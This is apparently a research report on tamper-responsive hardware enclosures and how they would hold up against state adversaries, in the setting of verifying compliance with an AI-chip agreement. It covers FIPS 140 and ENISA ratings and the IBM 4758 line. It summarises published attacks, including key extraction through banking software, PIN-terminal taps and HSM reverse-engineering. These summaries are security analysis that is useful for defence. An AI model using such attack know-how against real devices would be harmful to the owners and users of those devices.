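# How well tamper-responsive enclosures hold up against state-level adversaries

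## Tamper-responsive hardware and how it is tested

Tamper-responsive hardware detects physical interference and reacts at once, usually by erasing the secrets it holds. Banks, for example, keep the cryptographic keys that protect customers' PINs in a hardware security module (HSM), a dedicated computer that stores and uses keys inside a protected enclosure. The idea is much older than electronics. Anderson (2020), in the textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*, traces it to weighted naval codebooks, which a crew could throw overboard, and to Russian one-time pads on cellulose nitrate, which burns fast. These methods needed an alert operator, and surprise attacks often captured the keys anyway, so designers began to build machines that reacted automatically.

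A bank keeps its own hardware security module (HSM) in a room it controls. Protecting a device is much harder when the adversary holds it. Suppose two rival governments agree to limit what they do with AI chips, and each wants evidence that the other complies. A verification device is hardware that produces this evidence. It would sit in a building belonging to the government that owns the chips (the prover) and send signed reports to the government that checks its claims (the verifier). The device signs each report with a secret key stored inside it. If the prover extracts the key, it can sign any report it likes and the verifier will see nothing wrong. The prover also has the resources of a state and can work on the device in private for as long as it wants. Can an enclosure keep the key secret and the reports true under those conditions?

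Anderson and Kuhn (1996) wrote in *Tamper Resistance* that the first question is whether the attacker can get at the device unobserved. Their example is a bank security module that a service engineer could defeat over two visits. Banks accepted this risk because the module stood in a computer room under observation, whereas a verification device would have no guard. Even in the bank, observation gave less protection than it appeared to, because, as Anderson remarks, a minimum-wage guard can hardly judge which tools a specialist should be using.

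### Kinds of protection

Weingart's 2000 survey, *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, compares tamper-resistant hardware to a bank vault. Steel or another tough material slows an intruder down, as in a cash machine, although thieves had recently been using towing chains and four-wheel drives to haul away whole machines. The most important weakness between rivals is that an intruder who works neatly and replaces what they removed may leave the owner unaware of the intrusion.

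Tamper-evident hardware leaves traces that an inspector can find. Weingart lists paint that bleeds a second colour when scratched, brittle packages that crack, and aluminium heat-treated to produce a web of fine cracks, unique to each piece, which an auditor compares with a photograph. These measures don't prevent tampering, and they are useful only if someone later inspects the device. The inspector must also be able to recognise a fake, since there had already been several cases of counterfeit holographic seals by 2000.

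Tamper-responsive hardware detects intrusion like a burglar alarm, but an isolated device has no guard to summon, so it destroys the secret instead. This is useful to a verifier with no staff in the room. A seal might reveal the theft of a key only months later, after the prover had been signing false reports the whole time, whereas erasure leaves no key to steal. Weingart recommends combining different kinds of layers of protection, since each requires different tools and skills to defeat.

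### One response cycle

The outer layer is usually a mesh, a dense pattern of conducting tracks around the electronics, often set in hard resin. A circuit inside measures the tracks continuously. When a drill cuts one track or connects two, the electrical reading changes and the circuit triggers zeroization, the immediate erasure of keys and other secrets. This has to work while the device is unplugged, so a battery powers both the monitoring circuit and the memory that holds the keys. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019), Immler, Obermaier and colleagues looked at several high-security enclosures and found that all of them used constant powered sensing, though their materials and geometries differed.

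Secrets are hard to erase reliably during an attack. In *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, Smith, Perez and colleagues (1999) report that they could not guarantee that a device under attack would have enough energy left to overwrite its memory. So they kept the secrets in static RAM, which needs power to hold data, and had the alarm cut that power and short the supply line to ground. This can still fail, because cold makes RAM hold its contents for longer, radiation can fix them in place, and memory that has stored one key for years may keep an imprint of it. A serious enclosure therefore has temperature, voltage and radiation sensors as well as a mesh, and the device's software regularly scrambles or inverts the stored data.

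Weingart considered physical destruction the only completely reliable method of erasure. Anderson describes some military equipment that keeps memory chips inside steel cans, each with a thermite charge just large enough to destroy the chip without letting gas escape.

More sensors also mean more false alarms. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, so a device that erases itself when frozen cannot travel reliably as ordinary freight. Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay and found them dead on arrival. According to Immler and colleagues, makers typically ship these modules by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs, and the keys are still lost if the battery later goes flat. This is a nuisance for a bank but a serious problem for a verifier in another country, because an attack, a cold lorry and an old battery may all produce the same dead device. Some newer designs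 drop the battery and derive the key from random manufacturing variation in the enclosure itself, a technique called a physically unclonable function (PUF).

### Ways of attacking a device

Probing means reading signals inside a running chip or circuit board, by electrical contact or optically. Fault injection means disturbing a chip, for example through its power supply or with light, so that it makes an error the attacker can use, such as skipping a security check. A side-channel attack infers the key from measurements of the chip as it computes, such as its power consumption, timing or electromagnetic emissions.

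In invasive analysis, the attacker opens a chip and alters or images its internal structure. In semi-invasive analysis, the attacker removes the packaging to expose the chip but leaves the circuitry intact and makes no electrical contact with it.

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a set of scoring rules from the EU's cybersecurity agency, separates attacks on the whole enclosure from attacks on the circuit board and attacks inside the chips. A mesh defends the enclosure, which is the outermost boundary. Most of the methods above require the attacker to get close to the chip, so a mesh that holds makes nearly all of them harder. A mesh does not protect against software flaws, and Anderson reports that the attacks he had seen on high-end modules exploited logical flaws rather than physical ones.

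### What a FIPS 140 level means

Most buyers can't test an enclosure themselves, so they rely on certificates. The most common is for FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, which the US and Canadian governments administer together. Anyone can claim compliance, but validation requires an independent laboratory to test the module and the two governments to then review the result. A module's overall level is the lowest it earns on any of the criteria.

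Smith and colleagues set out the levels as they stood in the first version, FIPS 140-1, whose validation programme began in 1994:

- Level 1 requires some design assurance and no physical security.
- Level 2 adds basic physical and software security.
- Level 3 "was intended to require substantial physical security", in their rather pointed phrase, and limits how a module may handle its secrets.
- Level 4 requires the module to withstand every physical attack that the laboratory tries, and its software to come with a formal mathematical model and a proof of security within that model.

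The IBM 4758 was the first device to reach Level 4, and its developers' account shows how much negotiation it took to apply that level's definition. The rule against undetected penetration seems to require the device to detect any hole at all, which no laboratory can test. So IBM, the laboratory and the US standards institute NIST spent a long time agreeing on what the best available penetration technology could do, and tested against that. Even the top level therefore shows resistance only to tools known at the time of testing.

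The levels are also unevenly spaced. Anderson writes that IBM engineers originally proposed six, and the standard took the lowest three as Levels 1 to 3 and the highest as Level 4. Experts could often break Level 3 devices without much trouble, and many of the better commercial products were designed to fall between Levels 3 and 4, a range the industry called "3.5" or "3+". However, Immler and colleagues found one HP module validated at both Level 3 and Level 4 under the later FIPS 140-2. The only apparent difference was that the Level 4 version also erased its keys outside a set temperature range, so a buyer can't infer the enclosure's design from a Level 4 rating alone.

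The current version, FIPS 140-3, took effect in September 2019 after about a decade of argument. Critics had complained that the old standard aimed at outdated technology and missed some side-channel methods. The new version keeps four levels but takes its requirements from ISO 19790 and its tests from ISO 24759. The changeover has been slow. NIST set September 21, 2026 as the date for moving FIPS 140-2 validations to a historical list, after which federal agencies may use those modules only in existing systems.

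### Scoring an attack

European certification explicitly depends on how much effort an attack takes. Under the Common Criteria, an international framework for security evaluation, laboratories look for the easiest attack that works and score its difficulty. A product passes if the score is high enough. Immler and colleagues write that some attack will always be possible, and the only question is how much effort it takes. Making a hole in the enclosure does not count as a break unless the attacker also reaches something worth protecting.

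ENISA's rules for enclosures divide an attack into two phases. In identification, someone develops the attack, shows that it works and writes down the steps. In exploitation, a different attacker follows those steps on another unit. The laboratory adds up points from both phases for time, expertise, knowledge of the design, sample devices consumed, equipment, and the window of opportunity, which reflects how long the attacker needs with the device and the risk of discovery. A total of 35 points or more gives the top rating, resistance to attackers with "High" potential. A total from 25 up to 35 gives a "Moderate" rating.

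An invented example shows how this works:

| Factor | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | over a month: 5 | up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | experts in several fields: 5 | one expert: 3 |
| Knowledge of the design | restricted documents: 2 | public information: 0 |
| Sample device | functional: 2 | fully operational: 4 |
| Equipment | specialised: 3 | specialised: 4 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 |
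| Total | 17 | 15 |

The sum is 32, so a product with this weakness gets "Moderate". If the same product is in a bank, where the person repeating the attack needs a week or more with a device that other people are watching, it earns 5 extra points. The sum rises to 37, and the product passes at "High" with the same hardware. A certificate can therefore depend partly on the security of the customer's building, and those points no longer apply if the device is in a rival government's building.

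The companion rules for chips, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), set the "High" line at 31 points on a slightly different scale. They contain a useful warning about shared secrets. If developing the attack reveals a master key common to every unit, repeating it scores nothing at all. That is a class break, one that works cheaply on every device of the same type once somebody has developed it. (ENISA published both documents for information, before the European Commission had adopted these versions as binding. Earlier versions were adopted in January 2024.)

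### How strong an attacker does this test?

The oldest classification of attackers still in use comes from IBM engineers in 1991. Class I attackers are clever outsiders with moderate equipment and incomplete knowledge of the system. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders with specialist training and good instruments. Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists and buy the most advanced tools. Anderson points out that Class I attackers now rent Class III equipment, and that Class III now includes commercial competitors and university teams as well as national laboratories. Because Class III does not distinguish intelligence services from university teams, it is not much help in assessing how enclosures hold up against states.

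RAND (2024), a US research organisation, drew up a finer scale while studying how to stop the theft of AI models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce it. Each operational capacity level (OC) describes the resources behind a single operation:

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one, with limited expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | hobbyists |
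| OC2 | one capable professional | several weeks | up to $10,000 | individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from varied professions | a year | up to $10 million | many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | top priorities of the most capable states |

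OC4 operations are routine for the leading states, which can each run more than 100 a year. OC5 covers the few operations they care about most. An attack on a device that certifies a rival's compliance with an AI agreement could plausibly be one of them.

Certification can be placed only roughly on this scale, because the levels were not written with enclosures in mind. ENISA's chip rules put the testing of a new chip at about three person-months and state that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking it. That amount of labour falls between OC2 and OC3, though the laboratory may have better equipment than either would. For enclosures, the top band for time is "more than a month", so a five-week attack and a five-year attack earn the same points for time.

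Three months of laboratory testing can provide some evidence about a much longer attack. Laboratories see design documents that most attackers lack, and chip evaluators may get special samples with some protections switched off. Laboratories also estimate the time a real attacker would need, which can be longer than the time they spent testing.

Laboratory testing reveals little about resistance to techniques the laboratory doesn't know, and RAND's definition of OC5 assumes attackers with that kind of expertise. The score also fits states poorly because it counts the resources needed to develop an attack. RAND notes that governments build capabilities once and use them many times, so the cost of one more operation can be far below the full cost. For a state that already has the method, only the right-hand column of the score applies.

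A top certificate is therefore decent evidence that an enclosure would resist a skilled commercial laboratory. It is weak evidence that the enclosure would resist an OC4 attacker and almost no evidence that it would resist an OC5 attacker, so we can't infer from the certificate whether an OC5 attacker would succeed.

### Reading the public record

The other source of evidence is the history of published breaks, which is very incomplete. Makers keep their designs secret. Immler and colleagues complain that details of battery-backed enclosures are typically not public, and that one set of payment-industry test requirements, which includes the minimum track width for a mesh, is officially available only under a non-disclosure agreement. FIPS 140 requires vendors to publish a security policy for each validated module, but Smith and colleagues describe a common practice of splitting it into a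 public part and a proprietary one.

Most government work on physical protection is not public. When Weingart wrote in 2000, the US government had been working on it for over 25 years, and the results were still classified. This secrecy hides good defences as well as good attacks. Anderson and Kuhn, for example, mention chip coatings that the US military used widely but ordinary buyers could not get. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. They were describing attacks in general, most of which don't involve enclosures, but there is no obvious reason why attacks on enclosures would be an exception.

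A device with no published break may be strong, but it may also be that few people tried because it is expensive and hard to buy, or that those who succeeded work for an agency that would never say so. Anderson wrote in 2020 that the best modules in banking and government "withstand all known types of physical attack". In 1996, a senior official at a government agency read a draft of Anderson and Kuhn's paper and confirmed that nobody can keep the contents of a chip from a capable, motivated opponent; at most one can impose cost and delay. These statements are compatible because the official was speaking of chips, not of chips inside a good enclosure, and Anderson could speak only for the attacks he knew about. The lack of a published break is stronger evidence of security when capable people are known to have spent years trying to break the device and were free to publish if they succeeded.

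## The IBM 4758 and its successors

The IBM 4758 comes closest to meeting that condition. It was a secure coprocessor, a programmable HSM that can run its owner's software inside the protected enclosure, on a card that plugged into an ordinary server. Ross Anderson and his students at Cambridge attacked it from 2000 to 2005 and extracted keys, but only through the software.

### From wire to membrane

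The simplest barrier is potting, a block of hard resin around the electronics. Anderson writes in *Tamper Resistance* that potting by itself is inadequate against anyone who gets time alone with the device, because they can patiently cut away the resin with a knife and leave the circuits working.

IBM began its own research in 1983, according to Weingart, in *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor Hardware Architecture and Physical Security*, a set of slides by one of the card's designers. In the mid-1980s, on a system called µABYSS, IBM's engineers wound thin nichrome wire loosely around the electronics before pouring the epoxy. Anyone who milled, etched or burned their way in would probably break the wire, and the break would erase the keys. However, an attacker who wore the epoxy away slowly enough could expose the wires unbroken and bypass them. (In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov reached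 a working chip under wires of this kind, though in a small login token.)

Arnold (2020), a member of the design team, wrote in a mailing-list post (*Tech Digest, Vol 70, Issue 1*) that IBM announced its first HSM with this general kind of packaging, the 4755, in 1989. The 4753 followed in 1991, with a metal shield and a membrane printed with tracks of conductive ink. A tougher, chemically similar material surrounded the membrane, so anything that removed this material would very likely damage the tracks too.

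The 4758 kept this principle but made the tracks much harder to detect and connect to. Its membrane was a urethane sheet with four overlapping zig-zag conducting patterns, and IBM potted it in a chemically similar substance. According to Weingart's slides, IBM changed the design because the older ones either weren't good enough for FIPS 140 Level 4 or couldn't be manufactured.

Solid aluminium shielding sits inside the membrane. The shielding and a filter on the power supply block the electromagnetic and power signals that side-channel attacks rely on. If the shielding were outside the membrane, an attacker could cut a slot in it that would act as an antenna.

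### Erasing the keys

The 4758's alarm erased the keys by cutting the power to the static RAM that held them, a method that imprinting, cold and radiation can defeat. Anderson describes imprinting in a security module that had used the same master keys for some years. When it was next powered up, about 90% of the relevant memory bits took the values of the old keys, which was enough to recover them. An unpowered chip at the temperature of liquid nitrogen can hold its contents for minutes, which may be long enough for someone to get through the barrier.

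These effects are hard to predict. A product can pass a remanence test with one batch of RAM chips and fail it with the same make of chip bought a year later. The chipmaker has no reason to control remanence, since almost none of its customers care about it.

The temperature, voltage and radiation sensors therefore exist largely to protect the erasure itself. If the card gets so cold that its RAM might retain the keys, the alarm erases them while erasure still works. Smith and colleagues wanted this protection throughout the card's life, including when it had no power from a host computer. FIPS 140-1 offered the alternative of testing the module exhaustively under extreme conditions, but Smith and colleagues thought this impractical for any device with more than one complex component. The sensors also had to use very little power, because they ran on the battery whenever the card was unplugged.

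A later module, the 4765, erases data more aggressively. Its published security policy, IBM (2012), describes a memory chip that periodically inverts its stored bits to prevent imprinting. The inversion happens inside the chip, so untrustworthy software elsewhere on the card can't interfere. When the tamper alarm is triggered, the chip actively erases its most critical region within microseconds. The card encrypts its other secrets under keys held in that region, so they become useless at the same moment, even if their memory takes longer to discharge.

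### The first Level 4 validation

The 4758 received its Level 4 certificate in November 1998. The standard had no fixed list of physical attacks for the laboratory to try, so IBM's designers had to anticipate as many as they could. Smith and colleagues report that the tests covered the environmental sensors and penetration of the enclosure, but don't list the individual attacks.

The hardest issue was how large a hole could go undetected. Smith and colleagues don't publish the limit that IBM negotiated with the laboratory and NIST, but they wanted the next version of the standard to specify a maximum hole size and any conditions on the drill or probe. They also proposed a "Level 3½" for less valuable secrets, which would use the same kind of barrier but allow holes 10 to 100 times as large.

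The documents for the validation came to nearly 1,000 pages. The formal analysis of the software alone was longer and more complex than two PhD theses. IBM's team built a mathematical model of the software that starts the card and controls what it may run, and used an automated theorem prover to show that the software's security rules still held through power failures and tamper alarms. They mainly discovered that many of the card's internal checks were redundant. Learning to build the package on a production line was at least as complex as designing it.

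The proof covered the card's own control software but not the applications that customers would load later. FIPS 140-1 required the laboratory to attack the hardware freely but had no comparable rule for software. Smith and colleagues had used their own software penetration team during development, and they suggested that the next version of the standard require some free-form software attacks at its highest level.

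Not every 4758 had a Level 4 enclosure. The security company Cryptsoft keeps copies of old validation records, and one of them, *Certificate 117* (2000), shows that the 4758-023 reached only Level 3 for physical security. Another record (Cryptsoft, 2000) covers a 4758-001 together with its operating system. The enclosure kept its Level 4 rating, but the combination earned only Level 3 overall.

### Five years of attacks at Cambridge

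Years later, Anderson said of his group's work, "We never figured out how to attack the hardware of the 4758." The group was well placed to find a physical weakness. Its members had backgrounds in maths, physics, software and banking, and friendly manufacturers gave them competitors' products to break. IBM had published far more than usual about the 4758's design, and physically breaking the first Level 4 device would have earned them a reputation.

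This is some of the best public evidence that an enclosure can resist capable attackers, but it has limits. Anderson doesn't say how much of the effort went into the enclosure and how much into the software, where the group soon got results. A university group working for five years is probably closer to OC3 than to OC4 on RAND's scale, and the tools it used are more than 20 years old. The result makes it unlikely that the 4758 had an easily exploited physical weakness, but it is only weak evidence of what a national laboratory could have done.

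### The 2001 key extraction

Most owners of a 4758 used it to run IBM's banking software, the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA). The bank's server sends commands to the card, which carries them out using keys it is designed not to reveal. Anderson and Mike Bond found several flaws that let a programmer with access to the server extract PINs or keys by combining permitted commands.

Bond and Richard Clayton demonstrated this in 2001 and documented it in a set of University of Cambridge web pages, *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*. Triple DES (3DES) applies the old DES cipher three times, because a single DES key is short enough to find by trying every possibility. Broadly, Bond and Clayton used the banking software to get around 3DES, so they had to search only for single DES keys. They needed about 20 minutes of access to the device, one bank employee's permissions, an off-the-shelf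 programmable chip board costing about $1,000, and around two days of computing. They could then export the DES and 3DES keys that the software was protecting.

The enclosure didn't respond because nobody had tampered with it. On their own pages, Bond and Clayton describe the 4758 as "a pretty secure device from a physical point of view" with no known physical attack.

IBM released a revised version of CCA in early 2002 to stop the attack, and Anderson notes that later hardware fixed some of the bugs his group had found. Eliminating the whole class of problem was much harder. Many of the flaws came from compatibility with older equipment, and most rival modules were worse. Visa also occasionally required new operations to support new payment features, and these opened new holes in every maker's modules at once. Some makers responded by keeping a clean internal interface and putting the industry's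 required commands in a separate layer on top. Anderson says that many banks ended up buying expensive HSMs for formal compliance while relying on other controls to keep attackers away from the modules.

In *Part II*, a proposal for secure hardware on AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) write that nobody has publicly broken the Level 4 devices now sold by IBM and one other maker, Private Machines. They add in a footnote that an older IBM coprocessor "was broken". If they mean the 4758, only its software was broken. The attacks on the 4758 that Anderson describes all went through the banking interface, so they are not evidence that a Level 4 enclosure failed.

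Attacks through the command interface are still a problem for a verification device. A bank can limit who sends commands to its HSM, but a prover controls the computer connected to the device and can send it any commands it likes for years. On the other hand, the verifier could keep the most powerful permissions for itself. A device that only measures and signs also needs far fewer commands than a bank's HSM does, and it doesn't have to stay compatible with old cash machines.

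### What IBM changed in later modules

IBM followed the 4758 with the 4764, 4765, 4767, 4768, 4769 and 4770. By the 4765, it had moved the card's security software onto a separate processor so that a hostile application couldn't rewrite the code that controls the card. After a tamper alarm, earlier cards lost their secrets but could return to service, whereas a 4765 is permanently disabled.

The 4765 provides attestation, a signed statement by the device about what it is and what software it runs. The security policy describes an intended use that fits a verification device well, in which the computation happens at a remote site controlled by someone "who may benefit from tampering with this computation". The card signs with a private key that never leaves it, and a chain of certificates links that key to IBM's factory.

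IBM guarantees only that, if a signature is valid, either the stated application produced it on an untampered card or that application gave away its key. Even a perfect enclosure can't rule out the second possibility. Both governments would also have to trust IBM, which controls the factory certificate and the lowest layer of updatable software on every card.

How far the Cambridge result applies to these newer modules depends on how much the design has changed. Anderson wrote in 2020 that the 4765 "isn't hugely changed" apart from the bug fixes. Arnold, writing in the same year, accepted that the generations have a lot in common but called the current ones "quite different from the 4758". Arnold helped to design them and is probably the better guide. The materials have changed too. An archived policy for the 4764 at sec-certs, a site that collects certification documents, records new potting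 in 2005, as part of a move away from lead and mercury. The later modules therefore build on a good design, but five years of attacks on the 4758 didn't test their enclosures.

The newest module is the 4770, which IBM sells for its z16 and z17 mainframes and for some ordinary servers. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (August 2023) validates it at Level 4 and lists the firmware for the operating system and application layers, which IBM had left out of the 4765's validation. This is an improvement because the 2001 attack exploited an application. However, the certificate covers an interface called Enterprise PKCS #11, not CCA, the banking software that Bond and Clayton attacked.

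The 4770's certificate had a sunset date of September 21, 2026, NIST's cut-off for FIPS 140-2 validations. On NIST's schedule, the module should then have moved to the historical list, and it would need a new certificate under FIPS 140-3 to return to the active list. The previous module, the 4769, is already on the historical list, as NIST's *Certificate #4079* (2021) shows. A treaty that simply required "a currently certified Level 4 module" could therefore lose its approved hardware because a standard had expired, even if no one had found a weakness in the module.

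### The cost of staying on guard

A battery-backed enclosure has to work continuously from the factory until the end of its life, and any lapse destroys it. The 4765 warns when its battery drops to 2.8 volts. According to the security policy for the 4770, IBM (2023), the module erases its secrets and never works again if the voltage falls below about 2.4 volts. IBM recommends checking for the warning as often as possible and replacing the batteries as soon as it appears. For a verification device, either the prover's staff would have to do this or inspectors would have to visit in time.

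The modules also work only within a limited temperature range. IBM rates the 4765 for operation between +10 and +35 °C, which suits a well-run server room but not many other places. If the 4770 goes below about 0 °C or above about 83 °C while running, it stops until the temperature returns to that range, and it keeps its secrets. In storage or transit, temperatures below about −38 °C or above about 90 °C permanently destroy the secrets.

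The cold limit is uncomfortably close to the −40 °C that Anderson gives for aircraft holds.

It may be hard to determine why a module died. The 4765 records the type of tamper event, and the host computer can read the record. But the dead card has lost its signing key, so it can't sign the record to show it is authentic, and in a verification agreement the host belongs to the prover. The verifier would have to trust the prover's report or send someone to examine the card. Fewer false alarms would mean fewer such cases, and Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false alarms among the requirements for their own design.

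The enclosures are also awkward to make, because resin can warp a circuit board as it cures. IBM has patented a way to build the protection into the board's layers. Circuits Assembly's *IBM Invention Uses PCB Layers to Protect Encryption Codes* reports that this method needs much less resin, which could improve manufacturing yield and reduce repairs in the field.

*Tamper Proof, Tamper Evident Encryption Technology*, by Isaacs, Morris and colleagues, describes one of IBM's Level 4 packages, which IBM developed with W. L. Gore & Associates. The package combined a sensor mesh with monitoring circuitry, and Isaacs, Morris and colleagues judged it both manufacturable and reliable in the field. Gore has since discontinued its tamper-responsive envelope, so anyone building a verification device around that design would need another source for the mesh and would have to test the new enclosure from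 scratch.

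## Security modules and payment terminals that were broken

The Cambridge group never got through the 4758's enclosure, but researchers have broken several other security products, most of which had passed an official evaluation. In some cases, someone got through or around the physical protection. Other failures were in the software, as with the 4758's banking application, and left the enclosure untouched. The oldest failures were procedural. Staff abused their legitimate access, or their managers ignored the rules for handling keys.

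### The maintenance engineer

Bank security modules of the 1980s were steel boxes with switches that erased the keys when someone opened the lid. Some also had light or vibration sensors. According to *Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005), this gave little protection against service engineers, who came every year or two to replace the battery and could disable the alarm on one visit and take the keys on the next.

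Banks' repair procedure required staff to erase the keys beforehand and reload them afterwards. The master key came in two or three parts, which different departments kept in separate safes. According to *Tamper Resistance*, managers often gave all the parts to the engineer to save themselves the bother. One dishonest engineer got them to enter the keys through a laptop that logged everything they typed.

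Makers eventually moved the batteries and other serviceable parts outside the protected core, so that nobody had to open it for maintenance. It also helps if a verification device's signing key never leaves the hardware, as in IBM's 4765, because then no manager has a copy to hand over.

### The gap between Level 3 and Level 4

By about 2000, makers of the better products were setting the core in hard, opaque epoxy. An attacker would have to cut or drill through it, and either a guard would notice or the damage would show afterwards. Anderson describes this as the protection needed for the middle FIPS levels. *Surveying the Physical Landscape* (2017), a slide deck from the testing company UL, summarises Level 3 of FIPS 140-2 as resistance to penetration, plus a tamper response on maintenance access.

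At Level 4, FIPS 140-1 required an envelope around the whole module that detects drilling, milling, grinding or dissolving. An attacker alone with a Level 3 device may only have to get through the material without breaking the electronics, but at Level 4 they also have to avoid triggering the envelope.

Skorobogatov (2018) showed in *Is Hardware Security prepared for unexpected discoveries?* that epoxy may offer little protection without sensors. He attacked the Vasco Digipass 270, a small login token that keeps its secret key in battery-powered memory. Any interruption to the power wipes the key, and engineers commonly believed that nobody could open a chip's packaging while the chip was running. With the token in his possession, Skorobogatov opened the packaging in several minutes using laboratory chemicals, and the token still worked afterwards. He did not read out the key, but argues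 that this would have been possible with additional equipment. The paper includes no reply from Vasco.

Anderson cites this experiment as an attack on a live circuit protected by wires in epoxy, like IBM's early µABYSS. However, Skorobogatov's paper mentions no sensing wires, only the bonding wires that connect the chip to its board. It also says that such tokens are less well protected than devices with tamper-resistant enclosures. The experiment is therefore evidence against plain epoxy, but not against wire or mesh sensors.

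Anderson says modules in the "3.5" range are meant to keep out Class I attackers and to make attacks difficult for Class II and expensive for Class III. Such a module still gets a Level 3 certificate, so a buyer who looks only at the level can't distinguish it from one that barely passed.

### Two designs with the same rating

Level 4 certificates also cover very different designs. Immler and colleagues compared an HP Atalla module with an IBM module. In the HP module, two covers clamp together over the circuit board, and prying them apart opens electrical contacts and triggers the alarm. The mesh in the covers is a single loop of tracks 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart.

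IBM's module has a potted envelope with four layers of tracks, much like the 4758's. The tracks on the most sensitive layer are at most 0.3 mm apart, and there is also a light sensor inside. The layout differs from one device to the next, whereas HP's single loop cannot vary this way, and this makes it harder for an attacker to reuse what they learn by dismantling a spare.

HP's module passed at Level 4 as well as Level 3 once it had temperature-triggered erasure, perhaps because its covers had always been much better than Level 3 required. But Level 4, the top rating, covers both a coarse single loop and a fine, randomised, four-layer mesh. Immler and colleagues were comparing designs and did not claim to have broken either one, but a verifier would want to know which it was getting.

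HP's module needs two batteries on its carrier board and eight more on an expansion card. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, argue that relying on batteries limits security as well as convenience, because a circuit that must run for years on very little power can't measure the enclosure very sensitively. Makers have discontinued many enclosures, sometimes because they were suspected of being insecure, according to CCC's *Physical Unclonable Functions* (2019), the abstract of a talk at a German hacker camp. The speaker had used an online marketplace to buy modules rated up to Level 4 and had taken them apart, so an attacker may have little trouble getting samples to practise on.

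### PIN terminals

The clearest physical failure in a certified product involved much cheaper equipment, the Ingenico i3300 and Dione Xtreme, two of the most widely used PIN terminals in Britain. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined both in *Thinking inside the box*. They bought two of each online for less than $20 apiece. Visa had approved both models, and the Ingenico had also passed what APACS, the UK banks' trade association, called a Common Criteria evaluation.

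The Ingenico and Dione terminals protected their cryptographic keys fairly well, but not the customer's card details and PIN. The Ingenico had a switch that detected opening of the case, a sensor mesh that took up a whole layer of the circuit board, and a second, coarser mesh over the processor, which was set in resin. In the Dione, resin covered the processor and keypad together. However, the card and the terminal exchanged the card details and PIN over an unencrypted line, which an attacker could tap in both models. A criminal could then make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash.

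Visa's rules accepted a terminal if defeating its tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or if planting a PIN-stealing bug cost that much, took more than ten hours or was detectable. Drimer and colleagues tapped two models, one with a bent paperclip and the other with a needle. Attaching the tap took minutes with some practice. The equipment for recording and analysing transactions cost a couple of hundred pounds, according to their web page *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*. The alarm didn't go off when they repeated the attack for the BBC's *Newsnight* on a terminal in a London shop, with the consent of the owner and of the journalist whose card they used.

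The sensors mostly worked as intended, but the designers had put them around the wrong things. The banks had also chosen cards that couldn't encrypt a PIN, which saved perhaps $1 a card on 70 million accounts. An industry insider told Drimer and colleagues that the individual parts of a closely related product met or exceeded best practice, but that nobody had told the designers how their part fitted into the security of the whole. The core specifications for the payment system ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 on testing, and no single document explained how the parts were meant to work together to keep the system secure.

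A verification device could fail in the same way. If the prover can alter the measurements on their way from the AI chips to the device, the device will sign false reports even though its key is safe.

Drimer and colleagues sent a draft to the companies and authorities in November 2007, three months before they published. Ingenico never answered their questions. Visa downloaded the draft but didn't acknowledge it. Verifone, which by then owned Dione, passed responsibility to APACS, Visa and GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that also acted as the country's Common Criteria certification body.

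APACS replied that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods. It called the number of compromised terminals in the UK "minimal" and refused to withdraw the two models. Drimer and colleagues knew of two ongoing criminal cases in which the defendants were accused of stealing eight-figure sums.

GCHQ replied that the Ingenico terminal had never had a Common Criteria certificate. APACS had approved it on the basis of a secret report from a laboratory that it refused to name. GCHQ would let anyone call a product "Common Criteria Evaluated" and would object only to a false claim that it was "Common Criteria Certified".

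### Key theft through software

Two HSMs with Level 3 validation failed mainly because of their software. The first was the Luna CA3 from Chrysalis-ITS, a removable card used by certification authorities, the organisations that vouch for identities online. Bond, Cvrček and Murdoch (*Unwrapping the Chrysalis*, 2004) opened a card that had already stopped working, so they risked little by damaging it. They were surprised to find no potting inside. After less than a day of physical work, they could copy the card's software from its memory chips.

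Understanding that software took most of the remaining seven months. The main equipment was a logic analyser, which records digital signals, and an adapter costing about $100. For part of that time, about a third of the effort went on obsolete or needlessly convoluted code, so obscurity did delay the attack somewhat.

They eventually found an undocumented command that changed how a card decides whether another card is genuine. A working card would then export its private keys to an impostor through its normal backup function, without being opened. The attack still required authorisation from the card's Security Officer, who controls its settings. Anderson's shorter account leaves out this requirement. The requirement makes the flaw much less serious for a bank whose officer is honest, but in a verification agreement it would matter a great deal which government appointed the officer.

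Bond and colleagues presented the work partly as a way for owners to move their keys to another manufacturer's device. They include no reply from Chrysalis-ITS. In a Czech article on the same research, *Bezpečný hardware, který není zase tak bezpečný* (2004), they question the value of the card's Level 3 evaluation. The flaw was in the software, but the weak enclosure helped them find it, because opening one dead card exposed the code that the working cards ran.

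CoinDesk (2015) reported that a tester named Paya had found a software design flaw in a different Luna module, the SafeNet Luna G5, that let private keys out of the device. Paya was assessing the module for a new bitcoin exchange.

The second Level 3 case was more serious because the attack needed neither physical access nor a password. Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune of Ledger, which makes hardware for storing cryptocurrency keys, studied an HSM that, like the 4758, was a card inside an ordinary server. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the server. *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) reports 14 vulnerabilities, which they found largely by sending the card many malformed commands. At least one let an attacker run code on the card without logging in.

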